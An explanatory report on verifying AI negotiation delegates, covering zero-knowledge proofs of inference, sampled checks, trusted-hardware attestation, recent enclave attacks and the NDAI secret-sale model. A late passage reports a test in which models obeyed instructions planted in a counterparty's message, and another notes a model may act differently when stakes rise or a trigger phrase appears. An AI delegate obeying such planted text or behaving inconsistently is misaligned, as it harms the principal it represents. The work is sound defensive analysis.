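Nearly all of a language model's computation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the products. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992, lets a verifier check such a sum without redoing it. Suppose one step multiplies the weights 2 and 5 by the inputs 3 and 4, and Ben's delegate claims the sum is 26.

1. Ben's delegate draws a line through the weights, 2 + 3*t*, which is 2 at *t* = 0 and 5 at *t* = 1. The line through the inputs is 3 + *t*. It multiplies the two lines and sends Ana's delegate the product, 6 + 11*t* + 3*t*².
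2. Ana's delegate checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim. They are 6 and 20, which makes 26.
3. Ana's delegate picks a random *t*, say 10.
4. Ben's delegate gives the heights of the two lines at that point, 32 and 13, and proves that they fit the committed numbers. Ana's delegate checks that 32 × 13 = 416 equals 6 + 11 × 10 + 3 × 100 = 416.

Suppose Ben's delegate had claimed 27 instead. It would have needed a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add to 27, such as 6 + 12*t* + 3*t*². At *t* = 10, this gives 426 instead of 416. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than two points, so if the arithmetic is modulo 101, a random *t* exposes the false claim with a probability of at least 99/101. Sable draws its random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴.

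For two products, this takes more work than doing the sum, but each round halves the number of products. With four products, the first random number merges the four weights into two and the four inputs into two, which leaves a sum like the one above. A sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds, and a single sumcheck can cover a whole matrix of such sums. In the last step, the 32 is a mixture of the weights, which the prover can open from the commitment. The 13 is a mixture of the inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so it becomes a claim about that layer. The proof works backwards in this way from the reply to the prompt. A zero-knowledge version must also mask the polynomials and the opened values.

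### Looking up the rest

Some steps in a model, such as exponentials, would take a lot of arithmetic to prove. The prover instead shows that every input-output pair it used is in a fixed table of correct pairs.

Take a table of exponentials rounded to whole numbers, with the pairs (1, 3), (2, 7) and (3, 20). A random multiplier, say 10, turns each pair into a single number: 1 + 10 × 3 = 31, then 72 and 203. If the model used the first pair twice and the second once, the prover shows that

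1/(*Z* − 31) + 1/(*Z* − 72) + 1/(*Z* − 31) = 2/(*Z* − 31) + 1/(*Z* − 72) + 0/(*Z* − 203)

at a random *Z*. The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each row of the table, with the number of uses on top. A cheater who used the false pair (2, 8) would have 1/(*Z* − 82) on the left. No choice of counts on the right can make up for it, except at a few unlucky values of *Z*.

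This method, called LogUp, works modulo a prime *p*, so it can miss a false fraction that appears exactly *p* times, because the copies add up to zero. Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for a run of 16,384 tokens, far more than its prime, so it splits them into batches, each smaller than the prime.

### What a proof costs

Claims that proving one answer from a large model takes days apply to general-purpose systems from 2024 and earlier. Song cites ZKML, a 2024 system that took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove a run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a 13-billion-parameter model would take almost a week. But zkLLM, also from 2024, proved one pass of a model that size in 803 seconds, using sumcheck and lookups designed for language models.

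| System | Parameters | Tokens proved | Time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | 124 million | whole replies | 174 tokens a minute | 0.34 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 0.023 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | 221 seconds | 0.009 seconds |

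*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the figures for zkLLM and DeepProve, and warns that such results aren't directly comparable. DeepProve ran on ordinary server processors, and the others ran on graphics chips of different ages. Still, newer chips alone are unlikely to explain a factor of 17 per token between zkLLM and Sable, on a model more than twice as large.

Proving remains much slower than running the model, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Sable's record of a 16,384-token run contains about 600 billion numbers. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices for chip time. If Ben's delegate proved twenty replies, each 4,096 tokens long including its prompt, the negotiation would cost $1.28 more and last half an hour longer. This seems acceptable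 for a lease or a business deal, but not for a $5 book.

FlashProve, from Anthropic and several partners, has a higher overhead. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it uses about 72 times the chip time of running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. It reaches 111 tokens a second only by proving 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 17.4 tokens a second for a single request, so two delegates that can't share a batch with others would wait about a minute for 1,024 tokens.

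Checking a proof is much faster than generating one. Ana's delegate would need 17 seconds to check an 18.8-megabyte FlashProve proof, or 19 seconds to check a Sable proof of about 141 megabytes. If she trusts the company that made the chip, she could use remote attestation to learn which program is running, with a small fraction of the computation that either proof system requires.

### What each system leaves unchecked

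zkLLM proves a single forward pass, which is enough to check one next token. To cover a longer reply this way, Ben's delegate would have to prove the growing text again for every token. DeepProve proves a whole reply at once, but its published speeds are for models with 124 million and 270 million parameters, which would make poor negotiators.

Sable's proofs cover every token of a reply, the random choices, and the stopping rule, but they aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small part of the committed weights. Solberg calculates that a reader could reconstruct all the weights from about 19,000 proofs, and recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. The proofs also reveal intermediate values from the run, and the verifier has to see the full prompt. This works when the verifier is a customer who wrote the prompt, but not for Ana and Ben, because the prompt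 for Ben's delegate contains what Ben wants to hide.

FlashProve hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The provider makes the commitment once per model, which takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. Solberg lists several things that the proofs leave out:

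- By default a proof checks only one token, the most likely one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.
- It doesn't check random choices between tokens.
- If someone cuts a reply short, the rest still verifies as a shorter reply.
- Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words.

FlashProve's whole-number model also picks a different token from the 16-bit original at 7% to 9% of positions. The proof assistant Lean has checked the protocol's security proofs. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs all match.

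Song designed FlashProve-Next to keep prompts secret, noting that none of the earlier provers handles hidden prompts. In its main test, on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took about 103 times as long as running the model. The proof that the newest version is fully zero-knowledge is unfinished. A delegate that wants to prove what a capable model did with private data therefore has no ready-made system, although the components exist.

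### Checking only a sample

Proving takes much less computation if the prover commits to a record of the whole run and proves only randomly selected parts. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace full proofs with this kind of sampling, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the verifier can no longer be nearly certain that the whole run was correct.

How much that matters depends on the cheat. If a fraction σ of the run is wrong and the verifier checks *k* random parts, the chance of catching it is

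1 − (1 − σ)^*k*

Checking a few samples exposes a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, because almost all of its computation will be wrong. A small change is harder to catch. Song describes a system that proves five of the 163 blocks in a 70-billion-parameter model, three of them drawn at random, so a change confined to one block would escape about 98% of the time. If the prover makes the random draw itself, it can redraw every 12.5 milliseconds until the draw misses the altered block. Ana's delegate should therefore supply the randomness after Ben's delegate has committed to the record.

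FlashProve-Next also uses samples. The model runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and each sampled step is checked against the rounding error that an honest run on the chip could produce. The default setting is designed to catch runs in which at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. For such a run, each sample has at most a one-half chance of missing the errors, so the chance that all 105 samples miss them is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a prover that retried 2⁶⁴ times would have about one chance in two trillion of escaping detection. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth raises the number of samples in each of three groups from 105 to 691 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

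This default tolerates a few wrong tokens, which makes sense against a provider that wants to save money. In a negotiation, it gives Ana little protection compared with a check that covers every token, because Ben might gain by changing just one, such as the figure in "I can't go below $145".

Other methods do without proofs and compare fingerprints of the run. Song summarises three of them:

| Method | What the verifier compares | Reported accuracy or size |
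|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | a few large values from the model's last layer | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens |
| DiFR | a second run with the same seed, or compressed internal values | ranks a model rounded to 4 bits as more suspicious than the real one in over 99.9% of pairs |
| SVIP | the results of a small task computed from internal values | misses under 5% of substitutions, with under 3% false alarms |

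All three require a verifier who has the model's weights and can read the prompt. Ana could download the weights if Ben uses a public model, but Ben would still have to show her side his private data. They could send the data to an auditor instead, but the auditor would be a human mediator with access to everything.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead uses private inference, in which a server runs a model on data it can't read, to check the server's work as well. This is about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the guarantee is weaker, and the possible attacks depend on which method hides the data.

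Ana and Ben could also sample whole replies, since a prover can produce a full proof after the negotiation. Ben's delegate would commit to the prompt and seed behind every reply, and Ana's would then choose one reply in twenty for a full proof. A single false reply would go undetected 95% of the time, so Ben's deposit would have to exceed twenty times what he could gain from the lie. For FlashProve-Next, Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies, which would keep the total computation for proving close to that for running the model.

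### Proofs about training

Ana might also want to know how Ben's model was trained, for instance whether Ben used only records that both sides had approved. Xia and colleagues review systems that prove fine-tuning, in which a trainer adapts an existing model with extra examples. The trainer changes only a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, which keeps the work manageable.

One such system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours, so proving training still takes on the order of days. Another system, verifiable fine-tuning, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four large graphics chips and combines the steps into one certificate for the whole run. Both show that the updates followed the agreed procedure on the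 committed data, but not that the data was harmless or that the model Ben started from had no unwanted behaviors.

zkLLMPoT avoids the training steps altogether. It proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses, so the cost doesn't grow with the length of the training. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the operations that it covers took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could use it to confirm how well Ben's model predicts a set of fair negotiations without ever seeing the weights. But the score doesn't reveal how the model reached it or how the model behaves on other inputs.

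### What Ana knows once a proof checks out

A valid full proof shows that the committed model gave the stated output on the stated input. For this to be useful, Ana also has to know which model the commitment stands for. If the model is public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. Solberg insists that the party running the model must never supply the commitment, since it could commit to any model it liked. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills a nominally large model with weights that make most of the computation trivial. The proofs remain valid because the answers do come from the committed weights.

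The input matters as much as the model. An honest model can become a hard bargainer if Ben's private instructions tell it to bluff. His delegate could prove that the hidden prompt begins with rules both sides have agreed on, but a later line might tell the model to ignore them. Ben's delegate could also run the model repeatedly with slightly different prompts and send only the reply most favorable to Ben, along with a valid proof. To prevent this, Ben's delegate should have to commit to the prompt before it receives Ana's random number, and Ana's delegate should treat repeated failures to reply as a warning.

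A proof also doesn't show that the model's goals are as Ben describes them. Even the fastest of these systems checks one run at a time, and a model that is candid in one reply may behave differently when the stakes are higher or when a particular phrase appears. More proofs would only add more examples. To prove that the model is honest in every negotiation, somebody would have to define honesty as a precise condition on its weights and then show that the condition holds for every possible prompt.

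As with any committed program, the model that talks to Ana may not be the one that controls Ben's money. An account that pays out only on a valid proof solves this for the money it holds, but not for Ben's other accounts.

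## How trusted hardware is checked, what it costs and how it fails

Trusted hardware lets Ana find out which program handles her data with much less computation than proving every calculation would take. The processor measures the program once, when it loads, and signs the result.

### A session step by step

Suppose the delegates rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The software that runs all the virtual machines on a server, called the hypervisor, can normally read everything inside them. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's server processors prevent this. Intel's equivalent, TDX, follows the same pattern. For Ana and Ben, a session would go like this:

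1. A small security processor on the chip generates a random key for the virtual machine. The chip encrypts everything it writes to the machine's private memory with this key, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data. The chip also keeps a table of who owns each page of memory, which lets it detect a hypervisor that swaps pages or puts back old contents.
2. As the program loads, the security processor calculates its measurement, a hash that depends on every page.
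3. The program creates a key pair for encrypted connections, and each delegate sends it a random number. The program hashes its public key together with the two random numbers and asks for a report that includes this hash.
4. The security processor signs the report, which also contains the measurement, the firmware version and the machine's security settings.
5. Both delegates check the report. Ana's then sends 8, 6 and 2 over its encrypted connection, and Ben's sends 1, 6 and 9 over another.
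6. The program adds up the ratings and sends "Y" to both.

The measurement in step 2 builds up one page at a time:

new digest = hash(old digest, page contents, page address, page type, permissions)

The digest depends on the order in which pages are loaded. Suppose the rule were simply "triple the old digest and add the page", starting from 0. Loading a 5 and then an 8 would give 23, while loading the 8 first would give 29. With the real hash function, changing a single byte changes the final digest, and nobody can feasibly build a different program with the same digest.

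The key that signs the report comes from a secret fused into each chip during manufacturing. The chip hashes this secret repeatedly to get the key, using fewer hashes for newer firmware. The key for version 9 takes one more hash than the key for version 10. Someone who takes over a machine running version 9 can't pretend to have the update, because calculating the version 10 key would mean reversing a hash. AMD issues a certificate for each chip's key at each firmware version. It signs the certificate with a key for the processor family, which it has certified with its root key.

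The hash from step 3 ties the report to the connection, which lets Ana's delegate confirm that only the measured program can decrypt what the delegate sends. Without the hash, Ben could forward a genuine report from an honest machine while Ana's connection led to his own laptop. The delegate's random number shows that the report is new.

The program could also put the hash of a signing key in the report. It could then sign the "Y", and the account that holds the project's money could accept this as a payment order. But the chip can't guarantee that the result arrives, because whoever controls the server can switch it off or block its messages. If Ben controls it, his side could receive the "Y" and block Ana's copy. The delegates still need deposits or some other penalty to deter this.

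### What a delegate must check

A valid signature shows only that the report comes from a genuine AMD chip. Before Ana's delegate sends anything, it has more to check:

| Ana's delegate checks that | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| the certificates lead back to AMD's root key, and AMD hasn't revoked them | a fake chip, or one with a leaked key, could have signed the report |
| the firmware is recent enough | the chip could have a flaw that AMD has already fixed |
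| debugging is off | the host could look inside the virtual machine |
| the measurement is the expected one | the server could be running a different program |
| the report contains the right connection key and random number | Ben could be forwarding an old report, or one from another machine |

The delegate should carry its own copy of AMD's root key rather than download it, because someone who controls the network could substitute a fake one.

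Ana's delegate has to read the program's source code, compile it and calculate the measurement that the chip should report. This works only if the same code always compiles to exactly the same file, and even a date inserted by the compiler would change the file. If the delegate doesn't read the code, it learns only that the server runs the program Ben proposed. That program might send Ana's ratings to Ben, and the chip would still measure it and sign the result.

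The rule for choosing a plan takes a few lines of code, but the measurement of a virtual machine also covers its firmware and operating system kernel, which are far too long for most people to review. The measurement leaves out anything the machine loads after starting up, so the program should be part of the initial image. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, so there is much less code to trust. SGX is harder to use with complex software, so it suits a short voting rule better than a language model.

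Ana's delegate should also make sure that nobody can log in to the virtual machine. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that administrators of Kubernetes, the software many clouds use to manage programs, can open a session inside a protected virtual machine and read its data. To prevent this, they give decryption keys only to the measured application and turn off the functions that copy its memory.

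Even when the right program is running, the host can see which pages of memory the program uses and how long each step takes. If the program stopped as soon as it knew the winner, its running time could reveal something about the ratings, so it should go through the same steps whatever the ratings are.

A language model usually also needs a graphics chip, which has its own attestation. According to Schambach and colleagues, Nvidia's chips sign a report in reply to a random number. The verifier checks the certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the report's measurements with a list Nvidia publishes. The processor and the graphics chip encrypt the data they exchange.

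### How much slower a protected model runs

Adding six numbers takes no noticeable time with or without protection. Speed matters if Ana and Ben want a language model to read both their files inside the hardware.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protection lowered throughput by 4% to 8% on an Nvidia H100. The loss shrank as they processed more requests at once or longer inputs. They also ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a GPU, where throughput fell by less than 10%. When they spread the model over two processors, Intel's TDX lowered throughput by 12% to 24%, partly because the processors had to encrypt all data sent between them.

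The newer B200 can do better still. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with protection on and off. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four chips and about 3% on eight. But with stock software, losses reached 30% to 40%. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing, but they describe the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

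They traced most of the difference to the commands that the processor sends to the graphics chip. Each command passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a simulated model that needed 181 commands per step, a step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the software recorded the commands once and sent them as a single package, the slowdown shrank to 4%. Protection hardly slowed the chip's own arithmetic. Training on eight chips was still 10% to 13% slower, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

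A rented machine may perform less well than a carefully tuned one. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single H100 on Google Cloud. With confidential computing on, throughput fell 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17% for a 30-billion-parameter model, from 994 to 820. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure. The first token arrived 22% later with the smaller model and 28% later with the larger.

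The slowdown should be larger for two delegates with a machine to themselves than for a busy service, which spreads the fixed overhead over many requests. Schambach and colleagues found that protection on an H200 increased the time between tokens by 35% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 74% with one. Even the larger slowdown is small compared with that of running a large model under MPC.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

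Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced an attack called Battering RAM in September 2025. Their device cost less than €50 and gave them access to protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. An attacker needs brief access to the server's motherboard and, according to KU Leuven, leaves no trace. The attack works on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

TEE.fail followed in October and works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that costs under $1,000. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, said they extracted secret attestation keys even from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). With such a key, they could also make Nvidia's attestation succeed for a model that ran without any protection. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as the server's owner already does (Schneier on Security,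 *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, but leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it gave the same answer to the team behind Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD does sometimes release updates for flaws it considers out of scope, as it did in late 2025 for the flaw described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

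In a software-only attack from May 2026, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the server. Anyone with the root secret can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, and so can forge a report that appears to come from a fully updated machine.

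AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage of this a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that the extraction needed no action because it depends on that stage. The mitigation gives Ana little protection if Ben owns the server, because he decides which firmware it runs. Her delegate can still refuse all Milan processors, because AMD certifies each processor family with a separate key.

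A break in the signature scheme would let someone forge reports without physical access to the machine. AMD signs its reports with a 384-bit elliptic curve, but Intel uses a 256-bit curve, the size that Valsorda suspects is already weak.

### When one side owns the machine

Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one machine's memory once. Ben could use the key to sign a report for the agreed program while running a different one on an unprotected computer. The report would pass every check in the table, so Ana's delegate would send 8, 6 and 2. Ben's delegate could then report Y as 4 and get plan Z.

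*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX that cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes. WireTap's researchers used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data encrypted, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. They advised against letting just anyone join as a trusted machine.

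The makers designed this hardware for companies that rent servers from a cloud provider. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP users don't have to trust the provider's software, but they do have to trust the provider not to tamper with the hardware. That is reasonable with a large cloud provider, which has little to gain from one customer's secrets and a lot to lose if it gets caught. If the program runs on Ben's server, Ana has to trust Ben not to tamper with the hardware, even though he would profit most from her data.

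Ben might not spend $1,000 on equipment to get his favourite plan, but a company that negotiates with thousands of customers could buy the equipment once and use a stolen key against all of them, until the chip's maker found out and revoked the key. So neither principal should accept a machine that the other controls, unless the stakes are too low to be worth an attack.

### Hosting on neutral ground

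The simplest answer is to rent the server from a cloud provider with no interest in the outcome. Large data centres have guards, biometric locks and cameras, so an outsider would have trouble reaching the server. But an employee might reach it, and KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes.

A government can also demand data without touching the hardware. The developer at Ritual notes that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters can order a company to hand over records and forbid it to tell the customer. The encrypted memory should still protect Ana's ratings, but the provider controls the network and much of the surrounding firmware. The provider may also stop being neutral if it or one of its partners is the other side in a negotiation.

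Large clouds also make the source code harder to check. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware of its protected virtual machines only in compiled form. Microsoft publishes the source code of the layer Azure runs underneath the customer's system, but customers can't confirm that Azure is running this code. Ana's delegate could read every line of the voting program and still have to trust the provider about the software below it.

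### Proving where the machine is

An ordinary attestation identifies the program and the chip but not the building where the chip is located. Ben could promise to use Google's cloud and then run Google's published firmware on a server in his basement, and the survey's author says the attestation would look the same.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a second signature. Many servers have a separate security module, the TPM, for which the cloud provider can issue a certificate. The virtual machine produces one report from the processor and another from the TPM, and the verifier accepts them only if both describe the same virtual machine on the same physical server. Ben therefore can't pair a report from a processor in his basement with one from a TPM in Google's data centre. The system was built for Intel processors on Google Cloud. It doesn't work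 on AMD's chips, because they don't yet record enough about what loads after start-up.

The design gives Ana evidence that a particular company has custody of the machine, but she still has to trust that company not to attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that an attack would damage the company's reputation.

Few providers offer such evidence in a convenient form. Ritual's developer found that Azure signs a statement that a protected machine runs in its data centres, while Google had no such statement for its ordinary protected virtual machines. Amazon's Nitro system has the simplest signature to check, but it doesn't encrypt memory, so its customers depend on Amazon for everything. Intel has specified a way for any hosting company to vouch for its own machines, but the tools weren't ready when the survey appeared. A group of blockchain projects sends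 people to inspect individual servers, which would be hard to do for thousands of machines.

### Spreading trust over several machines

The delegates could also avoid relying on a single chip maker by using one machine with an Intel processor and another with an AMD processor. If both machines run the whole computation, a wrong result from one will show up as a disagreement. But both machines then hold Ana's ratings, so an attacker can read them all by breaking into either one.

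Secret sharing avoids this trade-off. If the machines run an MPC protocol on shares of the ratings, an attacker has to break into both. Using machines from two makers helps against a flaw in one company's design, such as the one in Milan, but TEE.fail works against both Intel and AMD. Someone who can open both cases could break both machines, so having different owners is at least as important.

Ana and Ben could even host one machine each. If Ben broke into his, he would find only its share of Ana's ratings. But he could also use a stolen key to hide that his machine had stopped following the protocol, so the protocol would have to withstand malicious parties.

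## Negotiating inside trusted hardware and forgetting afterwards

A program in trusted hardware can read a secret and then erase it, and the other side can check in advance that it will. This is most useful when the secret is for sale. Suppose Ana has invented a cheaper way to run Ben's business. She faces the disclosure paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Once Ben has seen enough of the idea to judge its value, he no longer needs to pay for it.

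The usual legal protections work only after the damage is done. If Ben signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and breaks it, Ana has to find out that he is using her idea and prove it in court, so many inventors prefer to keep quiet. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups by Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver, which found that many deals with investors never happen because the founder may fear imitation.

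### The NDAI model

Stephenson and colleagues propose that two AI delegates negotiate the sale inside trusted hardware. In their model, the invention is worth ω if Ben invests in it. Only Ana knows ω, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without Ben, she can get only a fraction α of that value. If ω is 0.5 and α is 0.4, Ana can make 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 alone, so a deal with Ben would create an extra 0.3.

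Without protection, Ana and Ben make no deal. If Ana reveals the invention, Ben's best move is to use it without paying, which gives him 0.5 and her nothing. Revealing only part of it doesn't help, because he can take that part. So Ana reveals nothing, and Ben won't invest in something he hasn't seen. She keeps her 0.2 and he gets 0.

With trusted hardware, the sale has five steps:

1. Ana learns what her invention is worth.
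2. Both principals decide whether to send a delegate into the hardware. If either refuses, they are back where they started.
3. Ben gives his delegate a budget, and Ana gives hers the invention.
4. Inside the hardware, Ana's delegate shows Ben's the invention and they bargain over the price. Each delegate then accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to Ben and the payment to Ana. If either exits, or time runs out, it deletes everything.

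The price comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from the deal. Ana gains whatever she gets above 0.2, and Ben gains whatever he gets above 0, so the delegates maximise

(Ana's payoff − 0.2) × Ben's payoff, where the two payoffs add up to 0.5.

The product is largest when the gains are equal, so each side takes half of the extra 0.3. Ben pays 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 and keeps 0.15. In general, the price is θω, where θ = (1 + α)/2, which is 0.7 here.

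Ana's payoff now rises with the value her delegate reveals, so she has no reason to hold anything back. Stephenson and colleagues show that if the hardware is secure and the delegates make no mistakes, full disclosure and a sale at this price is the only equilibrium. But they assume the even split. The hardware stops Ben from stealing the invention, but it doesn't stop his delegate from pushing for a lower price. If Ana's delegate reveals that she would settle for 0.2, it may well get only 0.2, and deleting the conversation afterwards won't change the price.

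Zero-knowledge proofs are a poor substitute here because Ben would have to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, gets a proof that the hidden item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and finds that he has bought an elephant. An answer can also be the secret itself. During the Second World War, news that a nuclear chain reaction worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. A delegate that can inspect the whole invention knows which questions matter, and if there is no deal, the hardware deletes the answers with the rest of the session.

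### How large a secret several providers can protect

Since attackers can break trusted hardware, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the invention into secret shares and giving them to machines run by different providers. At least *k* providers would have to collude to put it back together.

Suppose each provider's breach comes to light with probability *p*, independently of the others. The colluders get away with it only if none of the *k* breaches comes to light, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Each then gets an equal share of the secret's value, ω/*k*. Otherwise each pays a penalty *C*, mostly in lost business. Colluding doesn't pay as long as

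(1 − *p*)^*k* × ω/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] × *C*.

Solving for ω gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

ω = *k* [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] *C* / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.3, a single provider can protect a secret worth 0.3/0.7 × *C*, or about 0.43*C*. With three providers, the chance that nothing comes to light is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the limit rises to 3 × 0.657/0.343 × *C*, or about 5.7*C*. (One inequality in the paper gives the chance of detection as *p*^*k*, which is the chance that every breach comes to light. That would make three providers less safe than one. The paper's final formula and its appendix agree with the derivation above.)

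Most of this increase depends on the breaches being detected independently, which seems doubtful. Attackers would probably use the same method on all three machines, and TEE.fail works on both Intel and AMD. All three providers may notice if the method leaves traces, but perhaps none will if it doesn't.

| Three machines, *p* = 0.3 | Largest safe secret |
|---|---|
| Breaches come to light independently | 5.7*C* |
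| All the breaches come to light, or none does | 1.3*C* |
| As above, but one attacker breaks all three and shares with nobody | 0.43*C* |

For an attack that leaves no trace, as KU Leuven says of Battering RAM, *p* is close to zero and so is the limit.

Stephenson and colleagues think the error is more likely to go the other way, because a conspiracy of several companies is harder to hide than separate breaches. In a rough estimate for three colluders, they set *p* at 0.005 and replace the exponent *k* with *k*². This gives a 4.4% chance of detection and a limit of 0.138*C*. They put *C* at $7.5 billion, one provider's share of the industry's future profits from such services, which makes the limit about $1 billion. If detection were independent, the limit would be about $340 million with the same figures.

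Even the lower figure is far more than most principals need, but *C* is what the company would lose. A technician who breaks into the machines risks a job and a prison sentence, and may accept that risk for a secret worth $50 million. The limit also applies to the combined value of everything the attackers can take at once, so a hundred inventions worth $10 million each would already reach $1 billion.

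A more basic difficulty is that the delegates have to read the invention to discuss it. If one machine combines the shares, anyone who breaks into it gets everything, so the other providers add no protection. The machines could instead run the delegates on shares under MPC, but a large language model would need minutes or hours for each token.

### Delegates that make mistakes

In a second version of the model, Ben's delegate aims for the fair price of θω but misses it by a random amount that averages zero. Two safeguards limit the harm from these errors. Ana's delegate uses an acceptance threshold to reject any offer below the fair price, and Ben's delegate can't spend more than its budget. Ben doesn't know the invention's value in advance, so he can set the budget at θ, the fair price of the best possible invention, which is 0.7 in the example.

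If Ben's delegate offers 0.30 instead of 0.35, the sale falls through. If it offers 0.45, Ben gets the invention but gains only 0.05. At worst, it pays 0.70 for an invention worth 0.50, so the cap limits Ben's loss to 0.20 but doesn't prevent a loss.

Stephenson and colleagues calculate how large the errors can get before Ben would do better to stay away. With θ = 0.6, he still gains on average if the errors stay within 0.4 of the fair price, or within 0.6 if there is a budget cap. With θ = 0.7, the limits are 0.30 without a cap and 0.36 with one, which are about as large as the average fair price of 0.35.

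This is fairly forgiving, but half of all sales fail because half of the errors are negative. Ana's delegate could save most of those sales by accepting anything above her 0.2, but Ben's delegate would then have a reason to offer only 0.21.

Mistakes on Ana's side matter less. If her delegate leaves out part of the invention, she gets a lower price but still does better than she would without a deal.

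Assuming that errors average zero is optimistic, because a counterparty can cause errors deliberately. In Liu's test, models followed an instruction planted in the counterparty's message in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained one. Ana could hide a line in the description of her invention telling Ben's delegate to pay its full budget. If the delegate obeyed, only the cap would limit Ben's loss. Liu also gave one model a guard, written in ordinary code, to block unauthorised agreements. The guard stopped nearly all of them, but the model disclosed as many secrets as before because the guard didn't inspect its messages.

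### How a promise to forget changes a game

Deleting an unsold invention is one case of choosing to forget. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies games in which a player can take an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. Game theorists normally assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. The pill merges some of the player's information sets, which are groups of situations the player can't tell apart. The pill doesn't change the payoffs, and the player remembers having taken it.

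The other players also see the player take the pill. This condition is essential, since forgetting in secret wouldn't change how anyone else behaves. An AI delegate can meet it by running an attested program that deletes the data. (The attestation is worth only as much as the hardware, because someone who copies the memory during the session keeps the copy.)

One of their examples comes from Wei Dai, who also proposed merging AI systems. Suppose Ana's delegate sells Ben's delegate the same service two days in a row. The service is worth the same to Ben on both days, and Ana's delegate knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10.

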